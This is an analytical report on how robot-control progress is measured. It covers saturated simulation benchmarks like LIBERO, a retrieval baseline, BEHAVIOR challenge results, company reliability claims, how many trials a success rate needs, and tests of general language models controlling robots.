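OpenVLA, an open VLA from June 2024, completed 76.5% of LIBERO trials with its original fine-tuning method. In early 2025, Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang raised this to 97.1% by fine-tuning the same underlying model with a better method. Scores have barely changed since. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured reran nine public VLAs for *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (November 2026), and the best scored 97.7%.

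The table shows five of the nine, plus a retrieval system from the same study. LIBERO-Plus is a perturbed test, a copy of LIBERO with changes to features such as lighting or camera position.

| System | Published | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, 420 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | 71.9% | 42.9% |
| π0-FAST | January 2025 | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | 82.2% | 27.9% |
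| MolmoAct2 | May 2026 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| Retrieval, no policy training | November 2026 | 91.7% | 82.4% |

These scores are a poor basis for a trend line. The reruns of π0 and SmolVLA scored lower than their developers' published results, so the line would start too low. Chance could explain the remaining differences among the top scores. With 2,000 trials, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about ±0.75 points, and π0.5 has scored 96.9% in one evaluation and 97.7% in another.

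LIBERO is therefore saturated, and its flat scores since early 2025 can't show whether robot control has improved. The perturbed test, LIBERO-Plus, still has room for improvement, but the newer models in the study don't do better on it. π0.5 scores highest of the nine models, ahead of several from 2026. Its lead over MolmoAct2 is within the margin of error, but these results don't suggest rapid progress in robustness after April 2025.

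### When the scene or the task changes

The full LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the original tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ABot-M0, a VLA built on a 4-billion-parameter language model, without extra training. It scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, so its failure rate rose sixfold. Its log-odds of success fell by 2.0, slightly less than the 2.3 that OpenVLA gained from its new fine-tuning method.

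New lighting and new background textures had little effect on ABot-M0, which succeeded in 94.9% and 94.1% of those trials. But it succeeded in only 65.7% of trials with a moved camera and 60.8% when the arm started in a different pose. These two changes alter the relation between what the camera shows and how the arm must move, and the policy had learned that relation from one viewpoint and a narrow range of starting poses.

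LIBERO-Pro goes further. It rewords the instruction or restyles the objects, as LIBERO-Plus also does in part, but it also swaps the positions of objects and gives new tasks in familiar scenes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, collected the published results for π0.5:

| Test | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% |
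| Reworded instructions and restyled objects, average | about 96% |
| Swapped object positions | 20.8% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% |

The VLA nearly always succeeds when the movement it learned still works, but nearly always fails when the task needs a different one. According to Tang and colleagues, it tends to carry out the task it learned for that scene instead.

The training data is part of the cause. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a demonstration with hundreds of frames has hundreds of image-action pairs but only one instruction. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a network can learn to choose its movements from the images and ignore the instruction.

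Some LIBERO suites give the policy no reason to use the instruction, but the Goal suite does, because its ten tasks share one scene. π0.5 completes about 98% of the Goal trials, so it must use the words to tell those tasks apart. Yet it scored 0% when given a new instruction in the same scene. Xu and colleagues describe such policies as using instructions to identify a known task without understanding what the words mean, which fits the Goal results well.

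Training neural networks differently can reduce this weakness. Xu and colleagues first trained an action expert on images and movements alone, then added language. Their policy averaged 27% across swapped positions and new tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5. Tang and colleagues trained a general reasoning model by trial and error, without demonstrations. It completed 57.4% of the new tasks, though it scored much lower than π0.5 on the original LIBERO.

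### Solving LIBERO by lookup

Grachev and colleagues at the robotics company Sereact asked how much of LIBERO a program could solve by copying the demonstrations. Their system stores every other frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 frames in all, each with the movements that followed it. It has no trained policy.

At every step of a trial, the system uses a standard image-recognition network to compare the current camera images with the stored ones. It also compares the instruction, the arm's position and the time elapsed. It picks the 13 most similar frames, with at most one from each demonstration, and takes a weighted average of the movements that followed them. The closest frames count most, because a frame at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls off.

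This system completed 91.7% of LIBERO trials, outperforming three of the nine VLAs. It completed 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations, and 78.6% when it used only the nearest frame. Much of its success comes from having many demonstrations of each task and blending several of them.

When it ignored the instruction, the system still solved 99.6% of the Object suite, but its score on Goal fell from 97.6% to 8.8%, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The pictures alone are evidently enough to identify which of Object's ten tasks to do, so a high score there is no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

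The VLAs' movements do stay close to the training data, but the result doesn't prove that VLAs work by lookup. For five of the eight VLAs that the study could compare, the movements matched the retrieval system's predictions more closely than a human operator's unseen demonstrations did. However, π0.5 failed in 2.3% of trials, nearly three-quarters fewer than the retrieval system's 8.3%. On the Long suite, π0.5 scored 96.2% and the retrieval system 81.4%. Training adds something useful, especially in longer tasks, but the benefit shows up in only a small part of the 0% to 100% scale.

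Retrieval also did well on LIBERO-Plus, where it lost only 9.3 points, the smallest drop of any system in the study, and beat seven of the nine VLAs. Most of the benchmark's changes affect the images or the wording and leave the demonstrated movement usable, so a system can be robust to them just by copying movements. Xu and colleagues note that copying fails on LIBERO-Pro's swapped positions and new tasks, which makes those the better test of whether a skill generalizes.

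### One design, three simulators

A VLA design that saturates LIBERO can still fail often on other simulated benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained the same ABot-M0 design separately for two of them. It completed 85.5% of trials on RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tasks, and 47.8% on a set of tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot in the RoboCasa simulator. In the humanoid tasks, the policy sets 29 joint angles for the arms, hands and waist.

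The study also includes a rare test of whether a better language model makes a better robot policy. On RoboTwin, ABot-M0 scored 80.6% with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters, 85.5% with one of 4 billion and 83.8% with one of 9 billion, all from the same model family. Ma and colleagues trained each version only once, so the drop with the largest model may be chance. Even with that model, ABot-M0 succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials at hanging a mug, which needs precise contact. Larger language models are usually much better at written reasoning, so these results suggest that progress in reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to a VLA trained on demonstrations.

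### BEHAVIOR: whole household tasks

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, tests whole chores in simulated houses, such as clearing food from a table into a fridge, whereas a LIBERO trial covers a small part of a chore. The robot has two arms and drives between rooms on wheels, and the policy receives images from cameras on its head and both wrists.

In the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, teams trained policies for 50 of these tasks. Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won, reports that each task came with 200 demonstrations and took 6.6 minutes on average when a person steered the robot. The organisers then ran the best policies on ten hidden versions of every task, 500 trials in all.

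The BEHAVIOR Challenge reports two scores. Full completion is the share of trials in which every goal condition holds at the end. The Q-score gives partial credit based on the share of conditions that hold. If a robot has to put four items in the fridge and puts in three, it gets a Q-score of 0.75 but no credit for full completion. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by Q-score.

| Year and place | Full completion | Q-score | Test |
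|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st | 12.4% | 0.260 | 50 tasks, 500 hidden trials |
| 2025, 2nd | 11.4% | 0.251 | 50 tasks, 500 hidden trials |
| 2025, 3rd | 10.8% | 0.159 | 50 tasks, 500 hidden trials |
| 2026, 2nd | 41.2% | 0.615 | 100 tasks, 2,000 hidden trials |

In 2025, the top three teams were only eight completed trials apart, but the third had a much lower Q-score. Since a completed trial has a Q-score of 1, one can calculate that the winner's failed trials met an average of 16% of their goal conditions, while the third team's met only 6%.

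Tasks with the same Q-score can also have very different rates of full completion. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a Q-score of 0.700 on the public test versions for both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom, but seven complete successes in ten trials for the pie and only two for the bathroom. Full completion is the more useful measure for judging whether a robot can be left alone with a chore. The Q-score is better for tracking early progress, because it can rise before robots finish whole tasks.

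Robot Learning Collective watched its policy fail and found that tasks with no complete success usually contained either one very precise step, which human operators often failed too, or a sequence that the policy couldn't quite follow. Task length alone wasn't the main obstacle. Lack of memory was another problem, because a closed cupboard looks the same before and after the robot has put the plates inside, and a policy that uses only the current image can't distinguish the two stages. The team added a component that predicts the stage and passes it to the action expert.

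The demonstrations also contained only successes, so none showed an operator opening the gripper to try again after a miss. As a result, the policy often carried on after closing its gripper on nothing. The team added a simple rule that opens a fully closed gripper, and the robot then recovered from many of these misses. Part of the winning score therefore came from hand-written rules rather than from what the network had learned.

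### From 12% to 41% in a year

The second edition opened in July 2026. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and the number of demonstrations to 20,000 (1,950 hours), and used seven houses and gardens instead of three. Teams had until 16 October to submit, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 4 November.

The second-placed team, from the Chinese company Intellifusion, completed 41.2% of the hidden trials, with a Q-score of 0.615. Teams are ranked by Q-score, which gives partial credit, so the winner's must be at least that high. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same scores from the team's own tests, 40.9% and 0.613, so the policy doesn't seem to have been tuned too closely to the public test versions.

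Their system uses a world action model, a network that predicts future camera images together with the robot's movements. They started from Cosmos 3, a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind, and trained it on all the demonstrations. A second network estimates how far the task has progressed and switches between sets of weights specialised for picking, placing, opening and closing. They didn't test each part separately, so their results don't show how much the world action model contributed.

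The scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the houses and the time limit all changed. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 as Robot Learning Collective, entered again with an improved version of the same π0.5-based design, and their results help estimate how much these changes matter. Their policy's Q-score on the 50 old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Its score across all 100 tasks was 0.392, which implies about 0.413 on the 50 new ones.

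The new tasks were therefore slightly easier for this policy, but they raised its average by only 0.02. If they helped the Intellifusion system by a similar amount, they explain very little of its rise from 0.260 to 0.615. The time limit made the tasks harder, because it fell from twice the length of the average human demonstration in 2025 to one and a half times in 2026. Most of the rise is very likely real improvement at these simulated chores.

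It may still exaggerate the pace of robotics in general. Larchenko and colleagues say their 2025 policy was clearly undertrained, because its error was still falling at the deadline. Most of their work in 2026 went into training it longer and more efficiently. Scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly in its second year simply because teams have had more time to learn how it works and train for it.

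Their own entry finished ninth, although its Q-score on the public tests was 0.446 and it completed 27.3% of the trials, more than twice the rate of the previous year's winner. Part of that score came from GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot directly on some tasks where the trained policy was weak.

Full completion rose by 29 percentage points in the eleven months between the 2025 winner and the 2026 runner-up. That is a gain of 1.6 in log-odds, which means the odds of completing a task doubled about every five months. This rate is rough at best because it is based on only two results, from different task sets.

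### The AI Index's contrast

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts an 89.4% success rate on RLBench with a 12% rate on "real household tasks". A reader could easily conclude that robots work well in simulation and fail in real homes.

The contrast can't show the gap between simulation and reality, because the 12% appears to come from a simulator too. It matches the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner's full completion rate of 12.4%, and BEHAVIOR has no physical robots. "Real" makes sense as a description of the chores, which people do at home, but the robot did them in software.

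The two figures reflect a difference between tasks. RLBench, which researchers at Imperial College London released in 2019, has 100 short tasks for one arm at a table, such as opening a drawer or stacking cups. Most published averages cover only 18 of them. A program generates the demonstrations. BEHAVIOR requires two arms, movement through a house and several minutes of uninterrupted work.

The control interface also often differs. Many of the best RLBench systems output only the next important pose of the hand, and a separate motion planner moves the arm there. The leading BEHAVIOR policies output a stream of commands for the base, torso, arms and grippers. A small error in these commands can push the robot into a position that no demonstration covers.

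Task length probably explains a good part of the gap. If each stage of a chore succeeded 89.4% of the time, independently of the others, a chore with 19 stages would succeed 12% of the time. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 tasks of 2026 into an average of about four stages each, though they counted repeated steps as one. A chore with four stages would succeed 64% of the time at the same rate per stage. The individual stages must therefore also be harder than a typical RLBench task, unless a chore has many more separate steps than the division into four suggests.

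The contrast also doesn't show how fast scores are improving, because it includes only one score for each benchmark. BEHAVIOR's score was low but rising quickly. By the end of the second challenge, six months after the AI Index came out, it had risen from 12% to at least 41%, with the later score measured on a larger set of tasks.

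## Real robots: what works outside the simulator

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a physical robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes a project in which three coding agents each tried to develop a policy for pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement were less predictable.

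Most public evidence about physical robots comes from the companies that build them. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. They chose 14 tasks and judged the best robot for each on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means whether a skill still works with new objects or in new places. They considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today, because those repeat scripted movements. They then assigned each task to one of five stages:

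| Stage | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments shown | assemble IKEA furniture | cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab: some skills shown, with severe constraints | connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys | water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab: most of the task works under controlled conditions | sort packages on a conveyor belt | fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
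| Pilot: real use in a limited area | | | carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production: commercial use of proven value | pick and place varied items in a warehouse | | inspect sites underwater |

All three navigation tasks are in real use, but only one of the eleven others is. Rivière and Denain attribute this mainly to how much error each task tolerates. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off its intended path and still arrive, but a robot hand that is 10 cm off will miss the glass it is reaching for. Navigation also rarely requires controlling how hard the robot presses on things, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably.

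The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap. The underwater task explicitly requires no manipulation, and all three navigation tasks come from fields where companies already had working products. The evidence for the navigation reliability figures is also weak. Rivière and Denain infer from customers' years of use that underwater vehicles are well over 99% reliable, but customers might keep using a less reliable vehicle if a failed inspection is cheap to repeat.

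Being ahead doesn't mean improving faster, either. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is also a navigation system, had the slowest-growing time horizon in METR's comparison.

### Warehouse picking, laundry and furniture

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items in and out of storage pods, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain they estimate that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, but these figures were not measured from warehouse records.

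Those two estimates are far apart. A robot that is 99% reliable fails on ten items in every thousand, compared with one item for a robot that is 99.9% reliable. In log-odds, the gap is 2.3, the same as between 50% and 91%. A warehouse robot could therefore improve a lot and still be within the current range of uncertainty.

Both robots need human help for parts of the job. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for a human when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container. Unlike a home, a warehouse can organise its work around these limits.

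For laundry, the results depend on the item and on who is reporting them. The newest come from Sunday, a company developing a home robot called Memo. Every figure in this table is a company's own claim:

| Company | What the robot folded | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% success |
| Physical Intelligence | harder items, such as jeans | 75% success |
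| DYNA Robotics | over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% success, no human help |
| DYNA Robotics | over 200,000 towels for commercial clients | 99% passed quality checks |
| Sunday | laundry in unfamiliar surroundings | 99.1% success |

DYNA's towel folding is the best evidence of sustained work. Its robots folded 200,000 towels for ten clients over three months, with a 99% acceptance rate, which implies about 2,000 rejected towels. In the napkin run, one robot folded about 35 items an hour, roughly 60% of human speed. At that pace, a single robot would need more than 230 days of nonstop work to fold 200,000 towels, so either several robots must have shared the work or they must fold towels much faster than napkins.

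Rivière and Denain still classify laundry as validated only in the lab because their definition includes trousers, sheets and sweaters as well as towels and napkins, which are flat and nearly identical. Physical Intelligence's robot takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to deal with an inside-out T-shirt.

Sunday made its claim for its ACT-2 model on 17 July 2026, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), so it is newer than the Epoch AI assessment. It is more ambitious than DYNA's claim because it covers places where the robot hadn't worked before. If outside testers confirmed it for a normal range of clothes, it would remove one of the main reservations about laundry robots.

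There is no success rate for furniture assembly. The task is to build something like an IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes, without training on that model of furniture. The closest attempt is a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that holds planks in position for a shelf. It handles only one type of plank, the last plank has special handles, and a person puts in all the screws.

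### Why the assessment gives no growth rate

Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate at folding clothes and Sunday's 99.1%, reported within months of each other, are not directly comparable. The two companies used different robots, clothes and rooms, and each decided for itself what counted as folded. The more than fivefold gap in failure rates, 5% versus 0.9%, reflects these differences as well as any progress.

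Videos are even harder to compare. Most are short and heavily edited, so viewers don't know how many attempts the company left out. Some also run at varying speeds, which hides how slow the robot is. Figure, another robot company, released an unusual uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. However, Figure chose the packages and the workplace.

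Companies also usually fine-tune a model for each demonstration, so a new video may show only that a team collected data for a new task, not that its robots have become more capable in general. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, but it turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it learned that particular lock.

A list of tasks fixed in advance is better evidence, because a company can't pick only the tasks that suit it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of such a list says he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to need force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did both without them within months. That is surprisingly fast progress in what robots can do at all, but the company's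 average success rate on these tasks was only about 52%, and it trained on each task separately. Nobody measured earlier models on the list, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement.

A robot's reported success rate can depend as much on how successes are counted as on the robot's ability. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports a 99% success rate on precise jobs that include seating a graphics card in a computer. The robots had up to eight attempts at each subtask. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries. These robots used each failure to adjust the next attempt, so the calculation doesn't give their first-try success rate, but it shows how much retries can raise the reported figure. Retries are fine when a failed attempt does no harm, as with a misplaced card,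 but they don't help if the robot drops a glass.

Epoch AI could repeat its assessment every year with the same 14 definitions. It would then know when robots first assembled furniture, or when laundry folding moved from the lab into homes. It could also record whether skills were starting to transfer to new places, which a single success rate often doesn't show.

The stages can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they are in order but aren't necessarily evenly spaced. The step from early research to significant limits may not equal the step from pilot to production. A robot could cut its folding errors by 80% and stay in the same stage because no company had put it on sale. A company could also start a pilot because wages had risen or rules had changed, even if the robot hadn't improved. To measure a rate, the testers would need to run the same tasks on each year's robots themselves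 and publish the number of trials.

### How many trials a success rate needs

If a robot succeeds in 27 of 30 trials, its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. This range is a 95% confidence interval. A procedure that produces such intervals captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a success rate p over n trials, a rough margin of error is

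margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a 90% success rate over 30 trials, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The exact range extends further below 90% than above it because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives exact intervals for the same 90% rate. The interval is 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 trials and 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030. NVIDIA makes this argument while introducing its own simulator, where it is easy to run many trials, but the statistics are standard. At five minutes each, including resetting the objects, 1,000 physical trials would take a robot 83 hours.

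Measuring improvement takes more trials than measuring one robot's success rate, because both rates being compared are uncertain. If last year's model succeeds 90% of the time and this year's succeeds 95%, the new model fails half as often, but testers need roughly 430 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Robot researchers usually run far fewer. *RoboArena* (2025) describes 44 trials per policy, spread over 17 tasks, as representative. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

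High reliability takes an especially large number of trials to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot's true success rate is above 99%, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 3,000 to show 99.9%. Claims of 99% are nonetheless becoming common. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), for example, reports one from the company Generalist. DYNA's run of 850 napkins is long enough to support its 99.4% for that day, but those trials all came from one continuous session, so they provide little evidence about performance in another room or with another kind of napkin.

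The formula also assumes that trials differ only by chance, but in robotics the results depend partly on who sets out the objects. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of human tester on two tasks. Testers who had helped collect the training data tried to place the objects where they had been during collection. Newcomers followed their own reading of the instructions, and their results were unstable. The models' developers got the best results, because they learned where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the objects there.

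Yakefu and colleagues' remedy is to show the tester a transparent photograph of a reference scene over the live camera image. The tester moves the objects until the two match, so every model starts from nearly the same scenes. They found results more stable with this method than with experienced testers, though a model could in principle become tuned to the reference scenes.

### Looking for a trend in independent tests

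RoboChallenge is the closest thing to a repeated test on physical robots. The robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face published it with Table30, a set of 30 tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer and handling towels. Developers run their models on their own computers and control RoboChallenge's robots over the internet. The published percentages are consistent with ten trials per task, or 300 per model.

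Later Table30 results come from Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) and Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that collects scores. The table separates models fine-tuned for each task from single models that handle all 30. The grouping of the last two models is inferred from the older scores the two sources compare them with.

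| Model | Published | Fine-tuned for each task | One model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | 28.3% | 9.0% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 42.7% | 17.7% |
| Spirit v1.5 | January 2026 | 50.3% | |
| DM0 | February 2026 | | 37.3% |

π0 and π0.5 are successive models from one developer, Physical Intelligence, and the same team fine-tuned and tested both for the first column. This is the cleanest comparison available. The success rate rose by 14 percentage points in the six months between the two models, and the odds of success doubled in about 6.6 months. Chance in the trials alone allows a doubling time anywhere from about 4 to 14 months.

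Adding Spirit v1.5 slows the trend, with the odds of success doubling about every 11 months from π0 to Spirit. Spirit leads π0.5 by 7.7 points, but the margin of error is about 8, so the two could be equally good. Among the single models, however, DM0's success rate is more than twice that of π0.5, a gap too large to be due to chance. The odds in that column doubled about every six months.

The upward trend on these 30 tasks does seem real, with a doubling time for the odds of between six months and a year. That is similar to, or slower than, the five months estimated from the two BEHAVIOR challenges in simulation. Part of the rise may come from better fine-tuning. College volunteers trained the single-model versions of π0 and π0.5, and a company that fine-tunes its own model probably knows better how to get a good score. RoboChallenge also can't check which model a developer is running,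 although Spirit AI has released its model so that others can test it.

The π0.5 row shows how much scores depend on training. The same base model scores 42.7% with separate fine-tuning and 17.7% without it. That 25-point difference is larger than the improvement from π0 to π0.5 in either column.

Other tests on physical robots don't yet offer a series of results over time. RoboArena has no fixed tasks. Volunteers at different institutions choose a task, run two anonymous policies one after the other and record which did better. The results rank policies across many settings, but the ranking wouldn't change if every policy's success rate doubled. An old policy that stays in the pool can serve as a reference point if enough people test it. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 review, reports that some volunteers left their assigned evaluations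 unfinished and that RoboArena now marks scores based on few trials. Across three leaderboards, two of them in simulation, the review found no clear winner and noted that π0.5 had stayed competitive for much longer than language models of the same age.

The AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 drew 526 teams and ended with a final on humanoid robots in Vienna. The winner scored 43.47 points and the runner-up 35.66, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026). The points aren't success rates, and they can't be compared with the previous year's because AGIBOT had expanded the 2025 manipulation contest to include understanding and planning. *RoboDojo* (2026) ran ten policies on 18 physical tasks, with 180 trials each, and had expert human operators control the same robots for comparison. It could become more useful than the AGIBOT contest, because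 later results could be used to tell how much of the remaining failure comes from the policy and how much from the hardware.

### Old models on new tasks

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in September and October 2026. On one track, evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, made up their own tasks and compared two systems on each, for a total of 5,699 comparisons. Five of the eight systems were VLAs trained for the type of robot they controlled, and three were general models such as GPT-6 Astra. None had extra training for the task it was given. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any of six categories, such as stacking things or opening and closing them. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

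On the other track, the five VLAs each learned 20 fixed tasks from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site. Each then attempted every task 25 times. π0.5 completed 84.0% of the trials on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a pair of smaller arms. The contrast with the first track fits Rivière and Denain's view that transfer is the main bottleneck, though the evaluators' own tasks in the first track may also have been harder.

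Even with local training, results varied widely between tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 22 of 25 trials. A company could make either model look better just by choosing which task to film. On a walking humanoid, none of the five VLAs completed any of the five tasks.

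π0.5 was about a year and a half old at the time of these tests, yet it had the highest average on two of the three types of arm, ahead of newer models such as MolmoAct2. It also led on LIBERO-Plus in simulation. Among models that outsiders can train and test, then, the ability to learn a task from demonstrations doesn't seem to have improved much since April 2025. DM0's result on Table30 points the other way, and companies may have better models that they don't release.

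Nguyen and colleagues have published the demonstrations for their 20 tasks. Testers could run next year's models on the same tasks to measure how fast physical robots are improving without relying on company figures. Retesting π0.5 alongside the new models would show whether the robots or test sites had changed.

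## General reasoning models put in charge of robots

General models such as GPT-6 Astra, which most people use for writing, programming and analysis, can control a robot if other software sends them camera images and carries out their movement commands. Researchers can therefore test whether progress in planning and reasoning also improves robot control. The results depend heavily on the control interface, so comparing two models means little unless both used the same one.

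### Five ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study that Anthropic published in July, tested twelve language models on several robots. The models controlled them in five ways:

| Interface | What the language model produces | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | a twisting force for each joint, many times a second | applies the forces |
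| Controller code | a Python program that turns sensor readings into forces | runs the program |
| Training a policy | a reward formula, a network design and a training schedule | trains the network by trial and error, then runs it |
| End-effector movements | how far the robot's hand should move and turn, and whether to grip | works out the joint movements |
| Supervising a trained controller | a walking speed, an instruction, or a correction to a proposed movement | runs a separate network that coordinates the joints |

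Speed is the main obstacle to setting torques directly. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. Even without reasoning, current models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model computed its next command. Their torque results for legged robots show what the models could do if they were fast enough, but nobody could reproduce those results on a physical robot today.

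With controller code and trained policies, the model reasons before the robot moves, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it. Waiting is less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table, since the arm won't fall over. In the arm tests, the simulator kept running between commands.

### What Anthropic found

The robots ranged from toy machines, such as a pendulum to balance, to a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a humanoid Unitree G1 with 29, and a Franka arm with seven. One of the toy machines was a pinball-like game that the researchers invented for the study so that it could not have been in any model's training data. All the arm and humanoid tests were in simulation, but the researchers also tested some models on a real Go2.

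A composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, released about a year later. The score averages normalised results from every robot body and task except high-level walking. Because it combines different measures, such as how long a robot stays upright and how often an arm finishes a job, 0.389 isn't a success rate, and a doubling time calculated from the two scores would have no clear meaning.

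With controller code, the best models balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds. But when the starting positions included the robot lying on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, although newer models kept it balanced somewhat longer when it started upright.

On the 40 LIBERO tasks, models that directed the hand themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of trials. Mythos Preview scored highest, with 11 successes in 200 trials. These low success rates don't show some of the progress. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, even though it rarely finished the task. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

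Gains from one model generation to the next were steadier at the high-level interfaces. In one set of tests, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than when it directed the hand by itself, but worse than MolmoAct did without supervision. Mythos Preview trailed two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

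The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as on the familiar tasks, so they apparently couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones. A language model can therefore lower a VLA's success rate on familiar tasks and raise it on new ones, so a benchmark of familiar tasks will understate how much supervision helps.

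Even high-level control did not improve steadily. In eleven walking tasks, the model steered the quadruped by setting a speed and direction for a trained walking controller. The average score, out of 100, hardly changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, then rose from about 40 to 54 with Mythos Preview. Scores on some individual tasks changed more between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The score for noticing and correcting an incomplete turn rose 24 points, while the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

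### Locating the gripper and planning a route

Adding a cursor raised the arm's success rate more than any of the extra images did. The cursor is a red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model can move it and query what object is under it and how far away that object is. On a ten-task subset of LIBERO, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 successes in 50 trials). Depth maps and images with labelled objects had almost no effect.

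In the walking tests, a compass reading giving the robot's heading in degrees helped every model more reliably than the other aids. The models seem to have lacked exact positions and directions, which another picture doesn't supply. On the real quadruped, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until the researchers stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

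In one of the walking tasks, the model has no camera. It receives a top-down map of an L-shaped corridor and has to write the whole sequence of walking commands before the robot moves, so it can't correct mistakes along the way. Models generally struggled with this on the first try, so poor vision can't explain all their failures.

Practice runs on the same corridor helped every model. Mythos Preview did well after one example, while the Opus models improved over several. But on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished any trial after twenty practice runs.

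This looks very different from the planning competition tasks, where the best models wrote valid plans with more than 500 actions. In those tasks, a PDDL file states exactly what each action does, whereas in the corridor the model has to find out how far the robot travels on a given command, and every small error shifts all the later steps. The practice runs supply some of that information, which may be why one run was enough on the short course. The test separates planning from vision, but it still requires knowledge of how the particular robot moves.

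### Robot-use agents

Tang and colleagues gave their models no cursor and no VLA to supervise. Their November 2026 study is about robot-use agents. A *robot-use agent* is a general vision-language model that looks at camera images, reasons in text and outputs the robot's next pose. One round on LIBERO works like this:

1. The model receives images from a fixed camera and one on the gripper, along with the position and angle of the hand.
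2. It reasons in text, then writes how many centimetres the hand should move in each direction, how far it should turn, and whether the gripper should open or close.
3. Software converts the requested pose into joint movements, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and moves the arm until it arrives or something blocks it.
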